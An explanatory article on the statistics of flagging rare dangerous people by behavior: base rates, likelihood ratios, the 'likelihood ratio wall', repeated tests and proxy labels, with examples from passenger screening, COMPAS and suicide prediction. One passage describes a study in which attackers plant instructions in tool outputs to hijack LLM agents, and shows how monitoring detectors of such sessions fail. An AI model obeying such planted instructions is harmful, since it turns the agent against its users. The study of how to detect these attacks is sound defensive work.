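# Flagging rare dangerous people by their behavior: classifiers, false alarms and when a flag can justify action

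## What it means to flag a person by behavior

Flagging a person by behavior means picking someone out of a large population because what they did resembles what dangerous people have done. The actions may be journeys, phone calls, purchases or messages. A behavioral signature is a pattern of actions that an agency or company treats as a sign of danger. A classifier is a set of rules or a trained statistical model that sorts cases into classes. Here, it measures how closely each person fits the signature and flags those who fit it best. Border agencies run such systems on air passengers, intelligence services on phone users, police forces on the residents of a city, and AI companies on the people who write to their chatbots. The people they are looking for are very rare in all of these populations.

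### Names and patterns

To flag people by behavior, an agency describes what a dangerous person's record would look like, then searches for anyone whose record fits. It doesn't need a name to look for, unlike in the older method, where it checks each traveler or applicant against a list of people it already suspects.

European law allows both methods. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit may compare the records with databases of wanted people or run them against "pre-determined criteria". The United States Congress made a similar distinction in 2007, when it ordered federal agencies to report on their data mining. The reporting duty, now *§ 2000ee–3* of title 42 of the U.S. Code, applies to searches for patterns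 that point to terrorism or crime, but not to searches that begin with a particular person's identifiers.

Agencies want to flag people by behavior because watchlists have gaps. On December 25, 2009, a man on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear, and the government's database of known or suspected terrorists did not include him. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded in 2010 with rules that select passengers for extra screening even though nobody suspects them of terrorism, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. One of the resulting programs, Quiet Skies, looked for travel patterns "not unlike what terrorists have exhibited in the past", a TSA spokesman told Travel Weekly. In June 2025 the Trump administration was about to end the program, according to *Trump Administration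 Poised to End TSA's Quiet Skies Surveillance Program* (Pfalz, 2025).

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Taipale (2007) called the split between searching by subject and searching by pattern a "generally false dichotomy". This view has some merit, because people end up on a list after somebody notices what they did, and analysts often work out a pattern by studying the people on the list. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objects instead that the American statute's blunt categories have not kept up with the technology. Data mining software used to find a pattern for a person to interpret. Newer predictive systems both find and interpret the pattern, and some also automate the decision that follows.

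The two methods fail differently, though. List matching also produces many errors. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 fans for persons of interest. The software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. But each error was a mistaken identity, which an officer could in principle clear up by checking a passport. A pattern match can be wrong without any factual mistake, as when a passenger did book the flights that got her flagged but had an innocent reason.

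### From data to action

Suppose a woman books a one-way flight into the European Union two days before departure and pays in cash. She becomes part of the screened population just by flying on a route the system covers. Her airline sends her booking to the Passenger Information Unit. The law requires the airline to transfer 19 categories of data, and the unit must delete anything else it receives.

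Software then turns the booking into features, which are numbers or yes-or-no answers, such as the number of days between booking and departure, whether she paid in cash, and whether the ticket is one way. Her reason for paying in cash is not a feature, because nobody recorded it. The classifier combines the features into a score. In a trained model, the weight of each feature comes from past examples that people labeled as dangerous or harmless. In a simpler system, staff write the rules by hand. In its public account of Quiet Skies, TSA (2018) says that its intelligence staff develop "scenario rules" of this kind. A hand-written rule is in effect a score with two possible values, because a passenger either fits the rule or does not.

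The system flags a person whose score is above a threshold that people choose. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent travelers. If the woman scores above it, the Directive requires a human being to review her case individually before the unit passes anything to the police. After a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Europe's data protection regulators stated that the unit must hold the result back unless the review produces grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime (EDPB, *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, 2025).

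Reviewers have many false alarms to discard. The European Commission's own assessment found that automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six of the people it picked out, as the digital rights network EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. Reviewers also miss dangerous people and flag harmless ones. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) derives a limit on how often flags can be right when the target is rare, and the limit applies to human judgment as much as to a neural network. Review helps most when the reviewer has information that the score did not contain, such as the woman's explanation or what her employer says on a call.

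The last step is to act on the flag, and the possible actions range from mild to lethal. A chatbot may refuse to answer a question. An airport officer may search a bag for longer than usual, or an air marshal may take a seat on the plane. A company may report the flagged person to the police, which is called a referral. Officers may question or detain someone, and an armed force may kill them. A false positive rate that is acceptable for bag searches would be catastrophic for killings, so whether a classifier is good enough to use depends on the action as well as on any measure of the classifier's quality. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) would allow behavioral monitoring only near the mild end of this range, at most as a preliminary screen to find people who merit further investigation. It also insists that humans,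 never computers, bear full responsibility for what a program does.

### The four possible outcomes

Every person who goes through the chain ends up in one of four groups. Take an imaginary population of 1,000 people, 10 of them dangerous, and a classifier that produces these results:

| | Dangerous | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 108 |
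| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 891 (true negatives) | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Five measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In this population |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened population who are dangerous | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous people whom the classifier flags | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent people whom the classifier flags | 99 / 990 = 10% |
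| Precision | Share of flagged people who are dangerous | 9 / 108 = 8.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity divided by the false positive rate | 90% / 10% = 9 |

Machine-learning engineers often call sensitivity "recall", and medical writers call precision "positive predictive value".

Sensitivity is the chance that a dangerous person is flagged, and precision is the chance that a flagged person is dangerous. They are easy to confuse because both count the same nine people, those who are dangerous and flagged. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* discusses a blood test for prostate cancer where the same mistake is easy to make. About 86% of patients with the disease test positive, but this doesn't mean that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer. In the imaginary population, the classifier catches nine in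 ten dangerous people, yet eleven of every twelve people it flags are innocent.

The likelihood ratio connects the two figures. Before any flag, the odds that a given person is dangerous are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Once the base rate is fixed, the likelihood ratio alone determines precision. A ratio of 9 is higher than the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for the tools American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial.

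Precision also depends on whom the agency screens. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that medical researchers generally treat sensitivity and the false positive rate as stable properties of a test, while precision changes with the base rate. Run the same imaginary classifier on 1,000 people of whom 100 are dangerous, and it flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 innocent people. Half the flags are now correct, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Doctors rely on this effect when they test patients who already have symptoms. In an example from Scientific American, a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever should be compared with other people who have those symptoms, among whom the disease is far more common than in the general public.

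### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The imaginary classifier gets 9 dangerous and 891 innocent people right out of 1,000, so it is 90% accurate. A system that never flags anyone gets all 990 innocent people right, so it is 99% accurate even though it catches no one dangerous. If only one person in 10,000 were dangerous, its accuracy would be 99.99%. Google's teaching material for machine-learning developers advises against using accuracy when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

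Accuracy is misleading because nearly everyone in the population is innocent, so it mostly measures how many innocent people the system doesn't flag. It also gives every error the same weight, whether it's a missed bomber or a needless search.

A system's accuracy can rise even as it misses more dangerous people. Suppose the operators of the imaginary system raise the threshold, so that it flags only 5 of the 10 dangerous people and 20 of the 990 innocent ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5%, and precision from 8.3% to 20%. But sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, so the system now misses half of the dangerous people. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what happens to the people flagged and what the people missed go on to do.

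Another common headline figure, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a classifier ranks dangerous people above innocent ones across all possible thresholds. A high AUC is an achievement, but, as Pollanen points out, it does not directly measure how often a flag is correct at the threshold in use.

### Membership, intent and future acts

Whoever fills in the column headed "Dangerous" has to choose among at least three meanings of the word: a person who has belonged to a violent group, one who now intends to hurt someone, or one who will go on to commit an attack. These categories overlap less than one might expect, because a former member may have left the group years ago, a lone attacker may never have joined one, and someone with a real plan may give it up.

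In *Risk of What and Why?*, Clemmow, Fowler and colleagues (2024) analyzed records on 485 people accepted between 2012 and 2014 into Channel, a voluntary British government program for people whom professionals consider susceptible to violent extremism. Of the 485, 27.2% belonged to an extreme group. Only 7.6% showed signs of attack planning, such as reconnaissance or obtaining weapons, and 9.3% had committed some extremist action, a category that includes hate crime as well as violence. Far more, 47%, had threatened violence. A classifier that looked for group members here would face a base rate more than three times as high as one that looked for attack planners, and it would mostly flag different people. These figures don't count future attacks, and the researchers thought that most of the 485 would probably never commit one.

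Seaward, Marchment and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond binary* that "terrorist involvement" may be too broad a target for threat assessment. They sorted 404 referrals to a British mental health hub for counter-extremism cases into four groups, ranging from people who were only vulnerable to radicalization to people planning violence. Gender did not distinguish violent referrals from nonviolent ones, but it did matter among the four groups, as women were more likely to be referred because of vulnerability or possible travel to a foreign war. The researchers doubt that these findings hold outside their sample, but a trait can still be informative about some kinds of involvement and not others.

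Courts also have to choose which outcome to predict. Between 20% and 30% of American defendants released before trial are arrested again, but in most jurisdictions only 2% to 5% are arrested for a violent felony. Many published evaluations test risk tools on arrests for any offense. Pollanen warns that this can make the tools look more useful for detention decisions than they are for rare violence.

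The three targets also differ in how a flag can be checked. Documents or witnesses can establish that someone belonged to a group. Investigators have to infer intent from words and preparations, because intent itself leaves no record. Nobody can check a prediction about a future act on the day of the flag, and if the police step in and nothing happens, they may never learn whether they stopped an attack or troubled an innocent person.

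Official descriptions often don't specify what a flag is meant to detect. The European Union's directive refers to people who "may be involved in a terrorist offence or serious crime", which could cover a past crime, a current one or a plan. TSA described the targets of Quiet Skies as travelers who "may present an elevated risk to aviation security". When the GAO asked how TSA had assessed its rules, officials named one method, which was to count the Quiet Skies passengers whom the government later added to its watchlist. That count measures how many of these passengers other officials also came to suspect. It doesn't measure how many belonged to a terrorist group, intended an attack or carried one out.

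## Why most flags are wrong when the target is rare

Suppose an agency wants to detect people who will attack someone in the coming year. It screens a million people, 100 of whom are attackers. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 99 of the attackers and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged people are attackers, so the classifier's precision is just under 1%.

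The classifier is working as it should. A person picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker, and a flagged person has a 1 in 102 chance, which is roughly a hundred times higher. But because there were 9,999 innocent people for every attacker at the start, the flagged group still contains about 101 innocent people for every attacker.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, since perfect detection would add only one true flag. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half of its flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut false flags from 9,999 to 99, which means flagging only about one innocent person in 10,000.

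### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Write π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false positive rate. People who are both dangerous and flagged make up a share sπ of the population, and people who are innocent and flagged make up q(1 − π). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

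precision = sπ / [sπ + q(1 − π)]

Odds are easier to work with, because they compare the two groups directly. Dividing the dangerous flagged people by the innocent flagged people gives

sπ / [q(1 − π)] = [π / (1 − π)] × [s / q]

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a person is dangerous before anyone looks at the score, and the posterior odds are the odds after a flag. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 99. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of 1 in 102.

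The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the prior odds. In this population, a flagged defendant with no other evidence against them is 99% likely to be innocent. A prosecutor would commit the fallacy by telling a jury that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty because the system flags only 1% of innocent people.

### How strong a flag has to be

The same formula gives the likelihood ratio that a classifier needs. If an agency wants a precision of at least α, the posterior odds must be at least α/(1 − α), so

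likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

Pollanen calls this limit the likelihood ratio wall. For a precision of 50%, the first factor equals 1, so the required ratio equals the odds, before the flag, that a person is not dangerous. The table shows Pollanen's values for base rates from 10% to 1%. The last column applies the formula to the example of 100 attackers in a million people.

| Ratio needed for a precision of | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
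|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 3,333 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 29,997 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 89,991 |

Current tools for predicting violence achieve ratios far below those toward the right of the table. Pollanen estimates that they reach about 2 to 6, based partly on public records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS. The tool's "high risk" label for violence had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, a ratio of 4.3. The label was right 47% of the time, but only because 17.3% of these defendants went on to commit a violent offense by the dataset's broad definition. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent felony arrests before trial, a label with the same ratio would be right 12% of the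 time. One Florida county and a set of published AUC figures are weak evidence for a general estimate. Still, the required ratio at 3% is 32, more than five times the top of the estimated range. Heavier policing lowers the achievable ratio for the groups it falls on, because it puts more risk markers on innocent people's records.

Medical researchers face the same limit when predicting suicide. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that at a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a precision of 10%. They add that ratios as high as 33 or 99 are rare anywhere in epidemiology. They think more data and more complex models will probably bring only small gains.

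Rare outcomes also make a model hard to build, which is the second half of their "double whammy." If one person in ten has a risk factor that doubles a 1% risk, a study would need more than 14,000 people to detect the effect reliably. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten real cases for every factor examined, yet one American machine-learning study examined 2,978 factors with data on only 222 suicide events. By that rule, even an agency that had identified all 100 attackers in a million people could examine only ten factors.

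An agency can try to get a higher likelihood ratio from its existing classifier by raising the threshold. This often works, though it misses more real cases, and beyond some point the ratio may stop rising. A model in *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* predicted suicidal behavior among 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed it. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the patients without suicidal behavior, the model caught 12 of the 52 and had a likelihood ratio of 4.6. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of those patients, it caught one of the 52 and the ratio fell to 2. An estimate based on one patient is mostly noise, but a very high threshold for a rare outcome will usually leave only a few caught cases to estimate from.

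### Recalibration and ranking

A classifier's scores may be misleading as probabilities. If only 10% of the people it scores at 70% risk turn out to be dangerous, engineers can recalibrate it to give those people a score of 10%. This corrects the stated risk but doesn't make the flags more accurate, because standard recalibration keeps everyone in the same order.

In Pollanen's proof, f is any strictly increasing function applied to the original scores, so a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. A person's old score is at or above a threshold t exactly when their new score is at or above f(t). Using f(t) as the new threshold therefore flags the same people, with the same sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio. Some methods give several neighboring scores the same new value, which removes some possible thresholds but can't create a better one. Improving precision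 at a given sensitivity requires ranking people more accurately, which usually takes new information about them.

The AUC has a related limitation, because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous person scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. Each comparison involves one person of each kind, however rare dangerous people are in the population.

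Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the consequences for targets that are computer sessions. AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Detectors read the log of tool calls afterwards and flag sessions that look hijacked.

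One of the detectors had an AUC of 0.879. It caught 77% of the attacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4. About half the test sessions were attacks, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be roughly 80%. The researchers calculated that at an attack rate of 2%, precision would fall to 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

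At an attack rate of 2%, there are 49 harmless sessions for each attacked one. An AUC of 0.879 means that a harmless session scores higher than an attacked one about 12% of the time, so on average six of those 49 score higher than the attacked one. A second detector had a higher AUC, 0.936, but its precision at the same attack rate was still only 24%.

The false positive rate also depended on which innocent people were screened. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard. An agency that tests its classifier on average citizens may therefore get more false alarms than it expected when it screens people who go to the same places as its targets for work or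 family reasons.

The AUC is still useful for comparing models, though not for deciding what to do about a particular flag. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) recommend that researchers judge models mainly by their AUC and by how well their predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, because precision changes with the threshold and different users need different thresholds.

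### Matches on many attributes

Requiring many coincidences at once might seem to solve the problem. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, payments made and messages sent. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes, chosen in advance, is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵. On that figure, virtually no innocent person would match all 15.

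But the system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are roughly 7 × 10³² different sets of 15. An innocent person is extremely unlikely to match any particular set, but with so many sets, matching at least one is quite possible. An innocent person matches five attributes on average (1,000 × 0.005), and if the matches are independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of 15 or more matches is then about 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city with a million innocent people.

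This is still a much stronger test than the classifier with 9,999 false flags. If the city also contained 100 attackers and the system caught them all, 31% of its flags would be right. With ten attackers, the figure would be 4%. The calculation shows that quoting the odds against one particular combination is misleading when the system accepts any of an enormous number of them.

More data can increase false alerts. If the agency doubles the number of attributes to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, an innocent person matches ten on average, and false alerts rise from 226 to about 83,000 per million. A higher threshold would reduce them but could also miss some attackers.

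Real attributes aren't independent. Someone who works at an airport may match dozens of travel attributes just because of that job. Overlap like this makes high counts more common among innocent people than a model that assumes independence predicts. Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations may contain only about six independent pieces of information if each day resembles the weeks around it. This part of the argument is a rough approximation, and Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system to test the model on.

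DNA matching shows that a search for a rare target can succeed. A standard DNA profile matches an unrelated person with a probability of around one in a trillion, so only about one in a million searches of a million profiles would produce a coincidental match. The likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the low prior odds. A DNA search compares everyone with a single profile fixed in advance, whereas the surveillance system can find a match in countless ways.

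### Checking a tiny error rate

A vendor may claim that its classifier almost never flags an innocent person. An agency could test this by running the classifier on n people it knows to be innocent. Even if the classifier flags none of them, its false positive rate could be above zero, because a classifier with a false positive rate of q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of flagging none of the n people. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. A test with no flags therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

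For a precision of 50% in the example of a million people, the false positive rate must be about 1 in 10,000. To show that its rate is that low, the agency would need to test roughly 30,000 innocent people without a single false flag. For a precision of 90%, it would need to test about 270,000. The people tested would also have to resemble those the system will screen, including the ones who are hard to tell from attackers, and someone would have to notice any false flags. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial found none. The same question applies to an agency that reports no false flags.

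Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector that read the full text of each session. It had an AUC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate was still about 0.4%. At that limit, its precision would be at least 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks, but could be as low as 2% if only 1 in 10,000 were.

The detector was also largely recognizing templates, because the generator that produced the test sessions used a different template for each type of session. When the researchers ran the detector on sessions from another source, its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, and it flagged nothing. The rule of three accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the test cases come from the population the system will be used on.

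Sensitivity is even harder to check when real cases are scarce. If an agency has records on ten past attackers and its classifier flags all ten, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

A false positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) gives the example of a vehicle that scans a road for buried bombs. Its false alarms are easy to count, but the number of times it correctly stays silent depends on whether the road is divided into stretches of ten meters or one centimeter. Systems that read messages have the same problem. If the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 per message, and errors are independent, a person who writes 1,000 innocent messages has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged.

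### A second test

Doctors deal with low precision by testing again. *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* gives the example of HIV testing, in which one kind of blood test screens people and a different kind checks those who test positive. Suppose the agency does the same and gives its 10,098 flagged people a second test, also with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%.

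If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, it flags 98 of the 99 attackers and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people whom the first test flagged. Precision rises from 1% to 49.5%. The likelihood ratios multiply, so two tests with a ratio of 99 each act like one test with a ratio of 9,801. A third independent test would bring precision to about 99%.

If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it flags all 9,999 innocent people again, and precision stays just under 1%. Most real cases probably fall in between. If the second test repeats only a tenth of the first test's false flags, about 1,000 innocent people remain flagged and precision is about 9%, so even a modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of a second test.

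| How often the second test flags an innocent person whom the first test flagged | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% (the same errors) | 98 or 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

According to *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022), the number of independent positive results needed to reach a chosen precision is the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of a single test. With a test as strong as COMPAS, which has a ratio of 4.3, it would take seven independent positive results to raise precision above 50% in the population of a million. With a sensitivity of 39.6% at each step, fewer than two attackers in a thousand would test positive all seven times.

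Balayla also warns that repeating the same test under the same conditions may not be an independent observation, and prefers a different kind of test. For an agency, this means finding a different source of information. If one algorithm flags a woman's travel record because she visits her mother in a war zone, a second algorithm that uses the same record is likely to flag it too.

A company might use a second AI model to check the flags of the first, but language models often share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Taking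 a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These studies tested legal questions and forecasts rather than flags on people, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a company should still have to show that its second model improves on the first alone.

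Researchers can check whether two medical tests err independently only when they know who really has the disease, as in the setting that *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* considers. An agency that screens for future attackers seldom knows which of the people it flags are innocent, so it can seldom make the same check.

### A cheap first filter

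Low precision can be acceptable in the first stage of a longer process. Cazares describes an imaginary airport where 100 of 10,100 cargo items contain explosives. A simple scanner sounds an alarm for 90 dangerous items and 500 harmless ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. A slower and more expensive machine then examines those 590 items and sounds an alarm for 88 dangerous items and 25 harmless ones, which raises the precision to 78%. Together, the two machines catch 88% of the explosives, and the other 9,510 items don't have to go through the expensive one.

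The defense is sound for cargo but weaker for the million people, because the base rate is about a hundred times lower. With the same two machines, the first would flag 90 attackers and about 50,000 innocent people, and the second would narrow these to 88 attackers and about 2,500 innocent people. The final precision would be 3.4%. The approach also assumes that the first flag does little harm, which is more plausible for a crate than for a traveler.

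Staff can also lose patience with a filter. Cazares cites research in which operators responded late to alarms that were usually false, or ignored them. If staff ignore a filter's flags, it has almost no sensitivity in practice, however well it did in testing.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel make the best case for acting on flags that are nearly always wrong. They cite an economic study of how precise a suicide prediction model must be to justify its costs in American primary care. For safety planning and supportive phone calls, a precision of 0.8% was enough when predicting suicide attempts, and 0.07% when predicting deaths. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, required 1.7% and 0.2%. A classifier with a precision of 1% would meet three of these four thresholds.

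The argument works because a supportive call to someone who doesn't need it does little damage and may help. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had measured whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes, so the evidence of benefit still comes from economic modeling. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* quotes critics who fear "excessive intrusion or coercion" of patients who would never have died by suicide, and who worry that doctors will feel falsely reassured about patients the model doesn't flag. Both concerns are greater when the response is a police visit instead of a phone call.

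### A ranking that concentrates risk

A classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still help an agency narrow its search. The flagged group in the example is 1% of the population but includes 99% of the attackers. The much weaker multiple sclerosis model placed 12 of the 52 patients with later suicidal behavior in a group that made up 5% of all patients. The risk in that group was 3%, against 0.7% among all patients. A clinic that could call only a few hundred people would do better to choose them from this group than at random.

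Fanshawe and Fazel likewise think that learning that a patient's risk is 5% to 10%, when the average is 1%, can help a doctor who also examines the patient, as long as the doctor treats it as a 5% to 10% risk. A label such as "high risk" leaves out the figure, which is why Seyedsalehi and Fazel want models to report probabilities. Recalibration makes those probabilities more trustworthy, though it can't improve the flags.

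Pollanen proposes a similar remedy for courts. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, the report to the judge would state that the flag is correct about one time in nine, and that the court would have to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offense. Pollanen calls the second figure, which equals 1 divided by the precision, the number needed to detain. Flagged defendants have an 11% risk, almost four times the base rate. That may be a good reason to offer them more supervision than others, but eight of the nine would not commit a violent offense if released.

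### Cases that prevention hides

Preventive action can make a good classifier look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors see the warning and treat the patient, which prevents the drop. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will count this as a false alarm. Similarly, some of the 9,999 "innocent" people flagged by an agency might have become attackers if nobody had intervened.

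The effect can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a hospital where doctors act on a model's alerts. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured precision was off by about 65% in relative terms, although the model was as good as before. Hospitals could avoid the error by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients and tracking their outcomes, but those patients might miss treatment they need. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and correct the figures for them. Their method requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and few security agencies could supply one for their own interventions.

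Pollanen calls this the counterfactual objection and considers it the strongest one against the likelihood ratio wall. In the court setting, the worry is that judges detain the most dangerous defendants, so the records of those released understate the true rate of violence. Pollanen gives three answers:

- A judge needs to know how likely violence is if the defendant goes free, and the records of released defendants measure exactly that.
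- Detention prevents only a modest amount of violence. A study that compared defendants assigned to different judges found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a flag would need a ratio of about 16 to be right half the time, still well above 2 to 6.
- If detained defendants really are far more dangerous, then judges already recognize them without the tool. If the tool can't outperform judges on the people they release, there is little reason to trust it on the people they detain.

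The first answer weakens Pollanen's conclusion, though Pollanen describes it as making the analysis more conservative. If released defendants are safer than those detained, the true base rate for all defendants is higher and the required ratio is lower, so the published table overstates that ratio. The third answer assumes that judges identified the dangerous defendants without the tool, but they may have used it.

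The second answer is the strongest because it shows how many cases prevention would have to be hiding. With a ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range, a flag is right half the time only if the base rate is at least 14%. For the true rate to be that high when the recorded rate is 3%, prevention would have to be hiding almost four-fifths of the violence. For the agency with 100 known attackers in a million people, the hidden share would have to be even larger. Its classifier has a ratio of 99, so half its flags would be right if there were really 10,000 attackers. For every attacker on record, the agency would have to have stopped 99 others without ever learning that they were attackers.

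## How intent is replaced by something measurable

The calculations so far assumed that somebody could tell which people in a test population were dangerous. Nobody can do this if "dangerous" means intending to kill. An agency has to train its classifier on something it has records of, such as arrests or names on a watchlist, and hope that these correlate with intent. When they don't, the system does what its builders specified but not what they wanted, which is called a specification failure.

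More data does not help. Write D for "dangerous", L for the label in the training records and x for a person's features. With unlimited examples and a perfect learning algorithm, a person's score would be P(L | x), the share of people with those features who carry the label. The agency wanted P(D | x). The two are related as follows:

P(L | x) = P(L | D, x) × P(D | x) + P(L | not D, x) × P(not D | x)

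P(L | D, x) is the chance that a dangerous person with features x gets the label, and P(L | not D, x) is the chance that an innocent one does. The classifier would still rank everyone correctly if these chances were higher for dangerous people and didn't depend on x, but they usually vary with x. Suppose one traveler in 1,000 is dangerous on each of two air routes, but the police catch half of the dangerous travelers on the first route and a tenth on the second. A perfect classifier trained on the people caught will score travelers on the first route five times as high, although both groups are equally dangerous.

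The label, the features, the comparison group and the objective are the four places where an agency substitutes something measurable for what it wants to know.

### The label

The classifier learns to predict whom officials catch, arrest, suspect or list, because those are the outcomes in its training records. COMPAS, the commercial tool used on Florida defendants, treats arrests as a stand-in for crime by counting any new arrest within two years as reoffending, as Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness*.

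Fraud differs from a mistake only in what the claimant meant to do. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a classifier meant to flag fraudulent claims for the British government department that pays welfare benefits. Its label, however, was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so a claimant who lied got the same label as one who misread the form. More records of this kind would have made the classifier better at finding both. Independent investigators later found that its errors varied systematically with claimants' age, disability and other characteristics.

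Engineers usually test a classifier on records they held back from training, and those records carry the same kind of label. The classifier for the two air routes would pass such a test, because travelers on the first route really are five times as likely to be caught. Or suppose 90% of the people a classifier flags are on a watchlist, but only a fifth of the people on the list are dangerous. If the flagged people on the list are typical of it, about 18% of the people flagged are dangerous, although the measured precision is 90%.

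Comparing the classifier with a second tool can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests, and that this agreement would give "a false sense of security".

### The features

Even with perfect labels, the classifier can use only recorded behavior. A reporter who covers an insurgency may visit the same towns as its couriers and call the same people, and an American analysis of phone records ranked a journalist as a likely courier. Any classifier must give the same score to two people with the same features. If a travel pattern fits one courier and 20 reporters, aid workers and traders, the correct score for each of them is 1 in 21. Unlimited data would only make that figure more exact. To identify the courier, the agency needs a feature on which the 21 people differ.

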